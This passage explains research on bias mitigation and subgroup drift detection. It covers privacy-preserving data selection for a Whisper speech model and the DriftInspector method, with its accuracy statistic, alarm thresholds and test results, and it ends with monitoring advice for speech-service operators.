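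Live traffic often lacks the demographic details that such a search uses. In *Privacy Preserving Data Selection for Bias Mitigation in Speech Models*, Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025) therefore use those details only during development. They first find the failing subgroups, then train a classifier to identify recordings from those subgroups using the sound, the speaking rate and the recogniser's uncertainty.

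They used the classifier to choose extra training data for a small version of Whisper. Adding 6,912 recordings it picked from LibriSpeech cut the WER of the two worst subgroups from 25.9% to 12.3%. Adding the same number of random recordings cut it only to 25.0%, and choosing recordings by the speakers' actual details cut it to 12.5%. An operator could use the same classifier to decide which live recordings to transcribe, but would also have to sample the ones it rejects, in case they include failing groups.

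### Tracking the groups over time

DriftInspector, which Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, introduce, follows such groups after deployment. It lists every sufficiently large combination of attributes during training, then compares each group's accuracy in a reference period with its accuracy in the latest one as labels arrive. With r right answers and w wrong ones, its estimate of a group's accuracy is

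μ = (r + 1) / (r + w + 2),

and the test statistic is

t = |μ_old − μ_new| / √(v_old + v_new),

where v is the variance of each estimate. DriftInspector raises an alarm when t is above 5.

The threshold of 5 is high because there are so many groups. In the Adult census data, which has 14 attributes, the researchers monitored 192,099 groups. The usual threshold of about 2 would produce about 9,600 false alarms in a single comparison. With the higher threshold, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would trigger an alarm only if the group had at least about 630 labels in each period.

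Giobergia and colleagues tested DriftInspector by flipping the correct answers for part of one subgroup. On Adult, it missed 14.6% of these changes and raised a false alarm in 1.6% of runs with no change. DDM, a standard monitor of overall accuracy, missed 25.3%. But the smallest groups, with 1% of the records, had only about 41 labels per period. For a group that size, accuracy would have to fall from 90% to about 41% before t passed 5.

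One problem can also set off many alarms. When the researchers blurred photographs in one subgroup of a set of celebrity portraits, that subgroup ranked only 17th by t-value. Many of the higher-ranked subgroups were narrower versions of it, so an operator should look for what the top subgroups share instead of investigating each one.

DriftInspector suits services where labels arrive steadily, such as advertising, where the label is whether the user clicked. A speech service has to pay for its labels, and 1,000 random transcripts a month would include only about ten from a group with 1% of traffic. Its operator could track about twenty broad groups, defined by properties such as speaking rate and background noise, and pool several months of transcripts. With so few groups, a threshold of about 3 would be enough. Label-free alarms, such as those based on disagreement between models, could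 help the operator decide when to buy more transcripts. If a group passed the threshold, the operator could transcribe a fresh random sample from that group to confirm that performance had dropped.
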